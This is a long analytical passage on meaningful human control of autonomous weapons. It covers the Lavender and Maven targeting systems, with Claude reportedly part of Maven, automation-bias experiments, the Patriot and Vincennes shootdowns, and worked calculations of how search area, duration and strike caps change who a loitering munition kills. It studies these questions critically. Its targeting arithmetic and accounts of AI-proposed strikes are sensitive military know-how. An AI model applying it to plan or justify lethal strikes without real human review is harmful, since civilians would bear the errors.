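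The argument from speed supports exceptions for emergencies, since a soldier could die in the seconds an operator needs to decide. The sniper has at least shown what he is doing by firing, and the urgency lasts only as long as he is a threat. Even then, Anderson and Waxman would not consider a weapon lawful if it attacked whoever was shooting and took no account of civilians nearby, though they expect someone to build one soon. The commander faced no such emergency, because nobody on the road was shooting at her soldiers and she had all afternoon to arrange for an operator.

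### Fewer mistakes

The argument from accuracy is harder to answer, because it aims to protect the same civilians as the strict claim. Anderson and Waxman warn that a ban would avoid the risks of autonomous weapons but create another risk, that nobody develops automation that could make force more precise. They write in The New Republic's *Armed Robots* that it would be "morally wrong not to seek such gains", though they admit that nobody can be certain how large the gains might be.

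Heyns explains how a machine could do better than a frightened soldier, who may shoot at once when unsure whether a stranger is a fighter. A robot could move closer and fire only if the stranger fired first, since an army can accept losing it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has defended some autonomous weapons partly on such grounds.

Suppose that on roads like this one, soldiers who choose each target kill twelve civilians in every hundred strikes, and a munition that selects its own targets kills five. A rule requiring human selection would then result in seven more civilian deaths per hundred strikes. The families of those seven could also demand a justification, and they might find "we thought a human should decide" no better than a classifier's score.

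Heyns accepts this possibility and would still forbid fully autonomous attacks on people. He compares the rule with the ban on torture, which holds even where torture might save lives, and with limits on mass surveillance. But torture does something terrible to the prisoner, and it is less obvious that a lawful target suffers a comparable wrong when a machine selects him instead of a soldier, since he dies either way. The comparison will seem weak to anyone who doesn't already accept the dignity argument.

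In practice, an army may not have to choose between the soldier and the machine. The robots in Anderson and Waxman's first version help soldiers tell fighters from civilians while a human still makes the decision. A system could also stop a soldier from firing when it detected a child, without needing the authority to kill anyone. Amoroso and Tamburrini add in *Filling the Empty Box* that machine-learning systems are prone to strange and possibly catastrophic mistakes that a human would easily detect. If people and machines make different mistakes, and the human really checks, the two together could kill fewer than five civilians per hundred strikes. The argument from accuracy is strongest where nobody can check, for example because of jamming, but an army can also choose not to attack in those cases.

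### Weapons that already kill people nobody chose

Defenders of looser control can also say that for a century militaries have used artillery and mines, which kill people whom no human individually selected. If those deaths can be explained, a human evidently doesn't have to select each person.

Artillery is a counterexample when the officer knows who is at the place she shells. Mines are a poor precedent because many states have banned anti-personnel mines. Heyns observes that a commander could conceivably use such a mine lawfully in a particular case, but that the risk of abuse is high enough to justify a ban. He thinks the same reasoning may apply to autonomous weapons.

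Armed forces have sometimes wanted humans to have more control over target selection than their weapons allowed. An early version of the British Brimstone missile could only search for targets by itself, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. In 2007 the Royal Air Force issued an urgent requirement for a laser-guided version so that a human could pick the target.

### A strict default with exceptions

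Amoroso and Tamburrini seek a position between these two sides. They reject the Dutch government's approach, in which commanders exercise control while planning the attack, because conditions can change after they release the weapon, and the state then cannot protect the civilians it owes care to. They also reject a single strict rule for every weapon, since looser control may be enough for some defensive systems.

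They begin by identifying three functions of human control. People have to catch failures before a malfunctioning weapon hits civilians. Their involvement has to make it possible to hold someone responsible if the weapon breaks the law. And a moral agent, rather than a machine, has to make decisions that affect people's lives, bodies and property.

In their model, a human selects each target by default, either unaided or from a list that a program suggests (levels 1 and 2 on Noel Sharkey's scale). Looser control is permissible only where states have agreed on an exception. Each exception is an if-then rule that sets the level of control according to what the weapon is for, where it will operate and how it works.

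Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that human approval (level 3) could be enough for targets that planners have already chosen, because the operator only has to confirm that nothing relevant has changed. A weapon that attacks people in a place without civilians, such as a South Korean sentry gun on the border with the North, would need at least the same level, because a human still has to check whether the person targeted is wounded or surrendering. For purely defensive systems such as Israel's Iron Dome, a human who supervises and can veto (level 4) might be enough. Loitering, learning and swarming are reasons for stricter control because they make a weapon less predictable. They regard level 5, where no human is involved after activation, as incompatible with meaningful human control.

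The table applies the model to a ship's anti-missile gun and to the munition over the road.

| | Anti-missile gun | Munition over the road |
|---|---|---|
| What it is for | Defending the ship against missiles | Attacking people whom nobody has seen yet |
| Where it operates | Open sea, with few civilians | A road that villagers use |
| How it works | Reacts to fast objects heading for the ship | Searches for forty minutes with a trained classifier |
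| Control required | A human supervises and can stop it | A human selects each target |

An operator on the ship who sees an airliner on the screen can stop the gun if he has more than a few seconds. If he doesn't, the officer who switched on the automatic mode is the person to ask, and she can explain that missiles were approaching and 200 sailors were aboard. Nobody delegated a decision to kill, because the gun's intended targets are objects. If the gun shot down a friendly aircraft by mistake, her reasons might still justify having switched on the automatic mode, but they would not be reasons for killing the pilot.

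The model would have prohibited the commander's release of the munition. She would have needed a radio link and an operator to watch the video and personally select the man as the target. A human would have to approve each strike even on the empty road behind the enemy's front line, where a general judgement might satisfy IHL in nearly every case. If the enemy jammed the link, she could not use the munition at all. Amoroso and Tamburrini think this restriction is justified because they want to minimise the risk of unlawful attacks.

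Their exceptions are sensible, but the three functions don't support the strict default equally well. If weapons became very reliable, there would be less need for a human to catch failures. An army could make someone responsible by naming an officer to answer for everything the weapon does, although it is disputed whether a court could fairly convict her. Only the function of preserving moral agency would still require a human to decide on each person, and it depends on the dignity argument. A reader who rejects that argument could accept their method and end up with much looser rules than theirs for attacks on people.

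### What human selection adds to the explanation

A causal account doesn't require a human to have selected the target. If the records survive, an engineer can describe how the munition came to strike the man without finding anyone who chose him. Stop Killer Robots' *Autonomous weapons and digital dehumanization* (2023) points out that sensor processing determines the specific target and the exact time and place, but it goes too far in inferring that "no person is involved in making the decision to use force". The commander decided to use force, though not on whom, and a causal account that left her out would be false.

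Whether a human must select the target for an attack to be justified depends on the place and the law that applies. Human selection isn't necessary in the trench or on the empty road, except to protect an enemy who surrenders. On the road between the villages, the commander's general reasons are too weak to establish whether a man is a fighter or is hunting boar, so somebody had to look at him. In policing, human selection is necessary almost by definition, because the officer needs a reason to shoot this person now.

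The strict claim is too strong for war in general, though it gives nearly the right answer for this road. It remains uncertain what an army owes to the person it kills and to his family. Suppose the man really was a fighter, the commander's two sources were independent and reliable, and only fighters used the road after dusk. She could truthfully tell his family that he died because anyone carrying a rifle there at that hour was a fighter, which would be a lawful reason that applied to him.

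The family might answer that this is a reason for attacking whoever came along, and ask whether anyone had looked at their son before killing him. If they are owed a justification from someone who considered him, then human selection is necessary, however reliable the profile was. IHL doesn't give them a right to such a justification, and armies have never provided one to the families of soldiers killed by shellfire. A defender of the commander can fairly ask why a more discriminating weapon should create a new obligation. Heyns would reply that because every life is unique, someone has to "sign off" on the conclusion that force is really necessary, as far as possible in the particular case. The words "as far as possible" matter because a gunner under fire often can't find out anything about the people he shells, whereas the commander could have put a camera and an operator over the road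 that evening.

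## When a human approves targets that a machine proposes

Suppose the commander had assigned an operator to approve the munition's targets on the road. The munition's software marks the man and labels him "armed person, 0.91", and the munition circles until the operator accepts or rejects the target. This time, a person looks at the man before he is killed: the operator presses "accept" and the munition dives. This is human approval, level 3 on Noel Sharkey's scale.

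Whether the operator can justify the strike depends on what he did before he pressed the button. He may have watched the man for a minute, seen no animals or tools, seen him leave the road and lie flat when a car came, and concluded that he was a fighter. Or the man may have been the operator's fortieth target of the shift, and the operator pressed the button because the software is usually right. The log entry is "target accepted, 19:25" in both cases. In the second case, the army can give the family only the commander's general reasons, just as it would if no operator had been involved.

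### Systems that recommend targets

The best-documented cases of approval involve target-recommendation systems, which search intelligence data and list people or buildings that might be targets. Officers decide which of them to attack, and pilots or gunners carry out the strikes. Such a system is not itself an autonomous weapon, because it applies no force. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) classes Israel's Lavender, the most controversial example, as a decision-support system. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots also distinguishes between the two in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), which places autonomous weapons in Ukraine and links "military AI more broadly" to harm in Gaza and Iran.

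These systems still matter here because an officer reviewing a list of names is in much the same position as the operator over the road. If he accepts every name, the software in effect determines who dies, even though a pilot drops the bomb.

### What a reviewer needs

The operator needs evidence independent of what the software used. A view beyond the box around the man would show the operator the forty sheep, while enlarging the same six warm pixels would add no information.

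The operator needs enough time for the evidence to change his mind, and how much he needs depends on what he has to find out. Ten seconds may be enough to notice that the figure is a child, but not to phone someone who knows whether farmers work there after dusk. He also needs to be able to interpret what he sees, which includes knowing how this classifier tends to fail. If he has heard that it confuses hoes with rifles, for example, he will check whether the figure is holding a hoe.

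An operator's authority to refuse a target depends partly on his rank and partly on what happens after he decides. If his superior questions every rejection and never questions an approval, he will soon learn that approving causes him less trouble. Finally, the number of cases has to be small enough for him to keep judging each one properly. Even a well-trained operator with an excellent camera can't do that if the army sends him three hundred targets a night.

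### What a weak check does to the numbers

On the road where 10 of 1,000 people were fighters, the system flagged about 19 people, about 49% of whom were fighters. In the table, an operator also reviews each flag before the munition strikes.

| How the operator reviews | Fighters struck | Others struck | Fighters' share of those struck | Proposals rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% | 0% |
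| Rejects 20% of wrong proposals and 2% of right ones | 9.3 | 7.9 | 54% | 11% |
| Rejects 50% of wrong proposals and 2% of right ones | 9.3 | 5.0 | 65% | 26% |
| Rejects 90% of wrong proposals and 2% of right ones | 9.3 | 1.0 | 90% | 47% |
| Rejects 20% of all proposals at random | 7.6 | 7.9 | 49% | 20% |

The operator who catches a fifth of the errors saves two civilians, but the share of fighters among the people struck rises only from about 49% to 54%. An officer who defends a strike by saying that "a human checked it" therefore gives very little additional reason to believe that the man killed was a fighter.

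For that share to reach 90%, the operator would have to catch nine in ten of the system's errors, which would mean rejecting nearly half of its proposals. If his superiors had told him the system was 99% accurate on civilians, he might well conclude that the mistakes were his own.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

There isn't much evidence from military tasks on how many errors people catch. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) provides a baseline from 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each participant identified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile from features such as the shape of the tail, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, a supposed teammate, either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, then offered advice, and the participant could change the answer. The researchers decided at random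 whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. When an algorithm gave the advice, the estimated rate varied with how much they knew about AI. It was 20% for those with the least background, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the peak to overconfidence among people who know a little about AI. These rates measure deference rather than error, since some participants who switched were accepting good advice.

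In May 2025, for *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against the picture. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of all of these rounds with advice, and the comparison group did so in 9.0%. In the rounds where the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences between the groups.

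The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser had been extensively tested as when testing was still going on, while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think training may explain the cadets' better judgement, but they can't prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the comparison group. They had also identified more aircraft correctly during practice (77% against 52%), although the adjusted rates allow for that difference.

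Both groups reportedly rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, but this figure is weak evidence that distrust is a bigger problem than excessive trust. The number of rounds behind it is about what one would expect if every round with AI advice were included. The figure therefore probably includes many rounds in which the advice agreed with the participant's first answer and nobody rejected anything.

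The experiment probably made people more careful than a reviewer would be in a war, for two reasons. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas the operator over the road sees the machine's label first. The advice was also wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied. An army that improves its classifier may therefore make its reviewers less alert, while the errors that remain are the ones people find hardest to spot.

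According to a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, as summarised by Kahn and colleagues, the design measures that work best against misplaced trust make people question the machine's output and verify it for themselves. Explanations can make such trust more likely if they are simplistic or take a lot of mental effort to follow, especially among people who know little about AI.

This could happen on the road. A heatmap with a bright patch over the long object would draw the operator's eye to the object and away from the sheep, and he might take the patch as confirmation that the object was a rifle. That could happen even with a faithful map, and many maps are not faithful. Asking the operator what the person is carrying before showing him the label would make him look at the image, though it would explain nothing about the classifier.

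### Reasons for choices people did not make

An army could also require the operator to state his reasons. Research on choice blindness, the failure to notice that one's own choice has been switched, suggests that sincere reasons can be less reliable than they seem. In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of faces and asked them which face was more attractive. In some rounds the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the rejected photograph, and asked why the participant had chosen it. Participants noticed only about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, they explained a choice they had not made, and some cited details that only the rejected face had.

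The same trick also worked on moral opinions. For *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Hall, Johansson and Strandberg had 160 people fill in a questionnaire, then secretly reversed the meaning of two statements. When the researchers asked participants to discuss their views, 69% accepted at least one reversed statement, and many argued coherently for the opposite of their original answers.

Nobody's life depended on these answers, and a soldier may remember a strike far better than a participant remembers a face. The experiments show that a fluent, sincere reason is weak evidence that any reasoning came before the choice, but not that people never know their own reasons. An operator who pressed "accept" out of habit could honestly tell an investigator that he had seen a rifle across the man's chest, particularly if he had read on the screen that there was one.

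### The Patriot shootdowns

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars. Horowitz and Kahn describe a cascade of human and machine failures in the two incidents. The automated tracking and the system for telling friendly aircraft from enemy ones both failed, and army practice was to leave the automated settings on.

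The soldiers at the battery could not see the Tornado directly. They saw a symbol on a screen, produced by the same software that had misclassified the aircraft. They could truthfully say afterwards that the screen showed an incoming missile, which explains why they fired and may excuse them. But that account only repeats the software's classification, and approval from a second officer looking at the same screen would not have helped.

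Ignoring a machine can be just as deadly. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian aircraft, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own judgement instead. Frequent disagreement with the machine therefore does not show that a reviewer is good.

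### Lavender

In April 2024 the magazine +972 and the news site Local Call published an investigation of Lavender, a system that Israeli intelligence reportedly used to mark suspected members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The investigation relied on six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the summary in GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026), the system marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war, and an internal assessment found that about one in ten identifications was wrong.

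One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. TRT World's *Israel's AI system 'Lavender' decides who lives and dies in Gaza* quotes him as saying he had "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". According to the passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, the 20 seconds were spent checking that the marked person was male, and officers did not have to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choice.

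If that is accurate, the check could have caught only women whom the system had marked by mistake. If nearly all the wrongly marked people were men, the error rate would have stayed at about one in ten, or roughly 3,700 people on a list of 37,000.

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a statement to the Guardian, the IDF described the system as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people its forces may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require an individual assessment of the military advantage and expected civilian harm.

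A Washington Post investigation from December 2024, which the NZ Herald republished, gives some support to both sides. Its sources said Lavender scored people on how likely they were to belong to a militant group, which is hard to reconcile with the IDF's denial. But they also said vetting a recommended target took from three minutes to five hours, which is much longer than 20 seconds. Two of them said the army had required two pieces of human intelligence to confirm a Lavender prediction, but cut this to one at the start of the war. A soldier said some poorly trained troops attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at times the only requirement was that the target was male.

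Kahn and colleagues conclude from the Post's reporting that the early claim that reviews lasted seconds was likely incorrect, and that the army's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders accepted. Their conclusion seems too strong, since the Post's own sources describe cases with almost no check. The error rate is also uncertain, because GreatReporter points out that nobody has audited it independently, and Fortune (2024) could not verify the officers' claims. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* observes that outsiders can't fully judge those claims unless the IDF opens its systems to inspection. The best-supported claim is that checking became much less thorough early in the war, at least in some units.

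The rate would also have changed whenever the army moved the score above which a person became a target. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, an interview about their research on Lavender, Woodcock and Rehak (2026) say the military lowered this threshold on days when it had run out of targets but still had aircraft ready. They rely on journalism with anonymous sources, so this claim is also unproven. If it is true, some people became targets because aircraft were available, and reviewing their individual files would not have revealed that.

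The directives and the officers' accounts could both be accurate, but the explanation depends on why they differ. If analysts skipped checks that their orders required, automation bias may be part of the reason. If commanders reduced the checks, the analysts were following the rules, and whoever changed the rules has to justify the result. The war alone doesn't explain the shortage of time, since a hundred analysts working twelve hours a day could have spent an hour on each of 37,000 files in about a month.

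More hours of review would not have been enough without independent evidence. According to the Post's sources, belonging to a WhatsApp group with a known militant or often changing phones and addresses raised a person's score. An analyst who confirmed that a man had changed his phone three times would only have been rereading evidence the machine had already used. People in Gaza also change phones and move because of the bombing. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools the Israeli military used in Gaza relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

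The reports that reached senior commanders did not distinguish findings by algorithms from findings by people, so a commander with two reports about the same man could not tell whether the second confirmed the first or just repeated it.

### Targeting in the Iran war

The United States used a target-recommendation system on a large scale in the war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite images and other intelligence, and at the time it included Anthropic's language model Claude. Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026), citing the Washington Post's unnamed sources, says the system generated coordinates for hundreds of possible targets during the preparations and ranked the targets by importance.

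*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war and 13,000 in the first month. Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely performed as programmed and that the humans behind them may be unable to keep up.

These totals don't show how carefully anyone reviewed the targets. One person approving 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have had 86 seconds per target, but fifty people sharing the work would have had over an hour per target, and planners could have reviewed many of the targets before the war. To judge the review, an outsider would need to know how many reviewers there were, how long they took and how often they rejected a target. None of this seems to be public. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's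 performance.

Kahn and colleagues report that even before the war, an American unit of twenty people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that needed over two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Doing without the extra people does no harm if they mostly copied coordinates from one system to another, but if some of them also noticed when a file was out of date, the army has to replace that check with another.

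The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites the Guardian's report that Palantir's system also uses automated reasoning to evaluate the legal grounds for a strike. A lawyer could use this as a checklist and catch something she had missed. But a reviewer who receives a target with the legal argument attached can adopt the argument without forming a view, and the choice-blindness experiments suggest that he might later believe the argument was his own. David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, warned in the same coverage of "cognitive off-loading", in which people feel detached from a decision because a machine has done the thinking.

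On the first day of the war, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 165 people, many of them children, according to Iranian state media. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* relays American reports of a preliminary Pentagon finding that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. People familiar with the finding said the coordinates came from outdated intelligence. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and satellite images showed bright murals on its walls.

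These reports don't establish that Maven proposed the school, and armies have long bombed the wrong buildings because of old files. But the case does show what independent evidence means in practice. The proposed coordinates would have matched the database they came from, so a reviewer would have needed another source, such as a recent satellite picture, to see that the building was a school.

Some defenders of these systems expect them to reduce such mistakes by combining more information. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, examined early American use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm. Harm increased after Maven was introduced, though that alone doesn't prove Maven caused the increase.

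### Signs that someone really reviewed the target

An investigator can't observe what the operator was thinking, but an army can keep records that help her judge whether the operator reviewed the proposals or approved them out of habit. The most obvious record is the rejection rate. On the road, where half the proposals are wrong, an operator who rejects 2% of them is almost certainly not checking. The same rate might be fine for a system that proposes only air-defence radars and is nearly always right, so the rejection rate means little until someone has independently estimated the system's error rate.

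A high rejection rate doesn't prove much either. In the table, the operator who rejects a fifth of all proposals at random looks more conscientious than the one who catches a fifth of the errors, yet his rejections don't change the share of fighters among the approved targets. The army therefore has to test whether reviewers reject the right proposals. It could mix recorded footage of known shepherds into the real cases, with no weapon connected to the recordings, much as airports insert images of guns into baggage scans. An operator who catches a fifth of the errors would approve four out of five of the shepherds.

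Such figures depend on the army finding out whom it killed. TRT Haber's *Soykırımcı İsrail ordusu, yapay zeka sistemleri ile Gazze'deki kitlesel yıkımını*, from the Turkish state broadcaster, relays a claim by +972 that when a strike killed someone the algorithm had marked, the Israeli military recorded that person as a terrorist. If that is true, the military recorded each wrong approval as correct, and nobody could calculate an error rate from its records.

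Review times are also informative, and their spread is more useful than their average. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on every case, clear or doubtful, is probably not basing his decisions on the evidence. The system can log which images and reports he opened, and whether he looked at the area outside the box marked on the image. Personnel records can show what happened to reviewers who refused to approve targets, and how often a superior overruled them.

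An operator's recorded reasons come closest to a justification, but only if he gives them before the strike. To avoid simply adopting the software's reasons, he can record what he thinks he sees before it shows its label, as participants did in the aircraft experiments. "Armed person confirmed" only repeats the output, and the same sentence in two hundred files suggests that somebody pasted it. "Alone, watched for 70 seconds, no animals in the wide view, lay flat when a car passed" describes a particular man, and an investigator can check each detail against the video. If the video shows forty sheep, she can ask the operator why he recorded no animals.

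## Control through limits set before the weapon is released

An operator can make notes like these only if he has a picture of the road and time to study it. If the enemy jams the radio link, or the army has no operator to spare, people can still control the munition by fixing the type of target, the area, the duration, the number of strikes and the conditions for stopping before they release it. Somebody still decides how many people like the man on the road the munition could strike, and where and when, although nobody picks him out individually.

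*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by SIPRI and the ICRC, divides the measures into controls on the weapon's settings, controls on its surroundings, and supervision by people who can intervene. Whichever measures are used, the user must have "reasonable certainty" about the weapon's effects where she uses it. She must also exercise judgement in the specific attack, so an officer who copies last week's settings without thinking fails this requirement even if nothing goes wrong.

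To be reasonably certain of the effects, the commander must know what kinds of people and objects could trigger a strike during those forty minutes, though not each individual target. The ICRC thinks this is possible only if strict limits keep the number of possible outcomes small. *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* describes a sequence in which knowledge of the weapon and the surroundings guides the choice of weapon and the limits on its use, this makes prediction possible, and prediction helps to make people accountable.

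Armed forces have set such limits for decades. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues reported that people could restrict the targets of every existing autonomous weapon, as well as where and when it operated. The targets were typically objects, such as incoming missiles.

### The type of target

A limit on the type of target helps to explain why the weapon struck this kind of thing. It works best when the type is enough to show that the target is a military objective. Tanks, warships and air-defence radars are military objectives by nature, meaning that they contribute to the fighting because of what they are. An officer whose weapon hit an enemy tank can give most of her justification by saying that it was a tank.

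Other objects are lawful targets only for a time, such as a hotel while troops are staying in it. According to the ICRC, a weapon that reacts to the signature of a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to attack a merchant ship, but one meant for utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over could easily attack a similar truck full of fleeing civilians.

The commander's munition resembles the second weapon, because "a person on foot with a long object" could describe a fighter or a farmer. She could also set a list of places the munition must not strike, such as schools and houses, as Boulanin and colleagues suggest. The list would protect people in their yards, but it wouldn't improve her reasons for attacking people on the road.

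### The area

A limit on the area helps to explain why the strike happened where it did and who else the weapon could have hit. The surest way to limit the area is to use a weapon that can't move. An army can also change who is inside the area. For example, air-defence crews radio civilian ships and aircraft to tell them to stay away while the system is active.

Suppose the commander cut her four kilometres of road to the 300 metres around a ford that the fighters use. She would then have to find out who else crosses there, which is far easier than finding out who uses every path that joins the road. The limit works only if the munition estimates its own position correctly. The ICRC counts spoofing, in which an enemy sends false signals, among the dangers of using autonomous weapons in war. A munition that followed such signals might search the village while its log recorded that it was at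 the ford.

### The duration

A limit on how long the weapon can operate makes it easier to establish whether the facts the commander relied on were still true when the munition dived. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the gap between activation and strike could be hours, days or months, and that a longer gap generally makes the consequences harder to predict.

The search a commander must account for can be measured by multiplying its area by its duration. Searching four kilometres for forty minutes comes to 160 kilometre-minutes, while searching one kilometre for ten minutes comes to 10. This measure is crude, since ten minutes when people are walking home from a market may be more dangerous than an hour at three in the morning. But unlike Sharkey's scale, it distinguishes the road case from a munition that searches a province for a month.

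### The number of strikes

A cap on strikes helps establish how many deaths the commander accepted before anyone looked again. Each of her loitering munitions can strike only once, so the cap matters when she releases six or uses a drone that carries several grenades.

The cap doesn't make any one strike more likely to be correct. On the busy road, where 49% of the people flagged were fighters, a single strike would be about as likely to hit a farmer as a fighter, and ten strikes would kill about five people who weren't fighters. But with a cap of one strike, she could stop after the first mistake, provided somebody found out who had died.

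The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions, which bans certain weapons that scatter smaller bombs (submunitions), already uses a limit of this kind. According to the ICRC, a weapon falls outside the ban only if it meets conditions that include having fewer than ten explosive submunitions. Each submunition must be designed to detect and engage a single object and be able to destroy and deactivate itself.

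### Conditions for stopping

Conditions for stopping help explain why the munition carried on. The commander could set it to break off when the forty minutes are over, when it leaves the area, or when its camera detects more than two people together. Some existing weapons cancel their mission or destroy themselves in situations they were not programmed for.

Each condition must depend on something a sensor can register, so a rule for surrender would have to list in advance every gesture that might signal it.

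### The road calculation again

These limits can greatly change the result of the earlier calculation, even with the same software. On the busy road, 10 of 1,000 people were fighters, and about half of those the system flagged were civilians. Suppose the commander limits the weapon to the ford for half an hour, when 50 of the 100 people there are fighters. The system still flags 95% of the fighters and 1% of the others, which is 47.5 fighters and 0.5 others on average, so about 99% of the people it flags are fighters.

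If the estimate is right, this is a good reason to think that almost every strike would hit a fighter. The commander can say why she expected so many fighters at the ford and how rarely the system flags anyone else, and an investigator can check both claims. The investigator should probably spend most of her time on the number of fighters, because it comes from intelligence reports rather than tests. If only 10 of the 100 people were fighters, the share of fighters among those flagged would fall to 91%, and the rest would be civilians.

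If the errors are independent, an average of 0.5 civilians flagged per operation means there is about a 40% chance that the system will flag at least one of the fifty civilians. An army that carried out a hundred such operations should expect the system to flag about fifty civilians in total, and everyone involved could know this before the first operation.

Suppose the munition kills one of them. The army could tell his family that it had expected about one in a hundred of the people it struck to be civilians, and that it judged the attack lawful and worthwhile anyway. This explains why the army took the risk, but it isn't a reason for killing him. Under the proportionality rule, a commander may sometimes accept the foreseen death of a bystander near a tank, but the munition attacked this man himself, by mistake.

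The calculation is even less use to a surrendering fighter, because it counts his death as a success. If 5 of the 47.5 fighters flagged were wounded or giving themselves up, only 42.5 of the 48 people flagged, or about 89%, were lawful targets. No limit on area or duration would separate those five from the rest. The attack can also add to their number, because the first munition may wound fighters at the ford and a second could then dive on them.

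### Control shared among many people

The commander would probably not set all these limits herself. *Autonomous weapons*, a 2018 ICRC blog post by Merel Ekelhof, describes how armed forces divide such work. Ekelhof based her research on interviews and conversations with more than 50 people involved in targeting. In her example, an F-16 pilot attacks a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain. Before take-off, staff describe the compound, supply its coordinates, estimate the civilian harm and recommend GPS-guided bombs, and intelligence officers, legal advisers and a commander approve the target. The pilot typically can't see the compound. The computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. The pilot never gathers intelligence about the target or analyses the law.

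An investigator who questioned only this pilot would learn little about why the compound was a lawful target. Ekelhof concludes that it may be a mistake to ask whether the pilot has meaningful human control. She would instead ask whether the military organisation ensures control over the critical targeting decisions, and she calls what she found "distributed control". She also warns that new rules based on a misunderstanding of targeting could weaken existing law.

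In the ford case, an intelligence officer might supply the estimate of fifty fighters, an engineer the threshold, and a lawyer the advice on the boundary. Each would know part of the explanation, and the army would have to put the parts together. Ekelhof is right that nobody should expect the person who presses the switch to give the whole explanation.

Her example helps the commander less than it might seem, because people at headquarters had chosen that compound and shared control over an attack on one known place. At the ford, none of the people who share the work selects the man who dies. Boulanin and colleagues add that human involvement at earlier stages can't replace control at the point of use, where somebody has to judge the specific attack. An engineer who set the threshold two years earlier couldn't have known who would be crossing the ford.

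### How a limit becomes outdated

The limits stay the same after release, but the people at the ford come and go. Suppose that at 19:10 most of the fighters leave, and at 19:20 a crowd of villagers arrives, fleeing from shelling elsewhere. The table shows how many of the people present the system would flag at each time.

| | Fighters present | Others present | Fighters flagged | Others flagged | Fighters' share of those flagged |
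|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy road, for comparison | 10 | 990 | 9.5 | 9.9 | 49% |
| Ford at 19:00 | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
| Ford at 19:10, after 48 fighters leave | 2 | 50 | 1.9 | 0.5 | 79% |
| Ford at 19:20, after 150 villagers arrive | 2 | 200 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 49% |

Within twenty minutes, a flag at the ford is no better evidence than one on the busy road.

The change at 19:10 is easy to overlook because the system would still flag 0.5 civilians on average. But the commander accepted that risk in order to attack fifty fighters, and now there are only two.

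According to the ICRC, such changes become more likely, and larger, as the area grows, the search gets longer and the situation becomes less stable. It holds that the commander must allow for every relevant change she could reasonably foresee. She could hardly have predicted exactly when the villagers would arrive, but she could expect the fighters to move, as they do in any war. If such groups usually stay at a ford for a quarter of an hour, she has no good reason to let the munition search for thirty minutes.

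### Supervision, recall and deactivation

Boulanin and colleagues doubt that limits on the weapon's settings will be enough in most combat, and they think IHL seems to require human supervision in all but the most static and predictable conditions. Their supervisor has to notice when the assumptions behind the limits stop being true, but needn't approve each target. At the ford, he would watch for the fighters leaving or a crowd arriving. He could see either in an image too poor to show what anyone was carrying. If he kept watching and let the munition continue, the commander could explain why her judgement at 19:00 still held at 19:25.

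A supervisor also needs a way to act on what he sees, such as recalling the munition or deactivating it. The ICRC wants autonomous weapons to allow such intervention in time. It says those that don't would need a mechanism that destroys or neutralises them, with a backup that deactivates them once they no longer serve the purpose they were launched for. A timer that destroys the munition after thirty minutes limits how long the danger lasts, but it doesn't protect the villagers who arrive at 19:20. The ICRC warns that such features don't by themselves satisfy the duty to take precautions.

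People often supervise machines poorly when they rarely have to intervene. Boulanin and colleagues describe the "out-of-the-loop" problem, in which someone who has had little to do can't work out what is happening quickly enough in an emergency. After the Patriot shootdowns in 2003, the commander in charge asked how to keep soldiers vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

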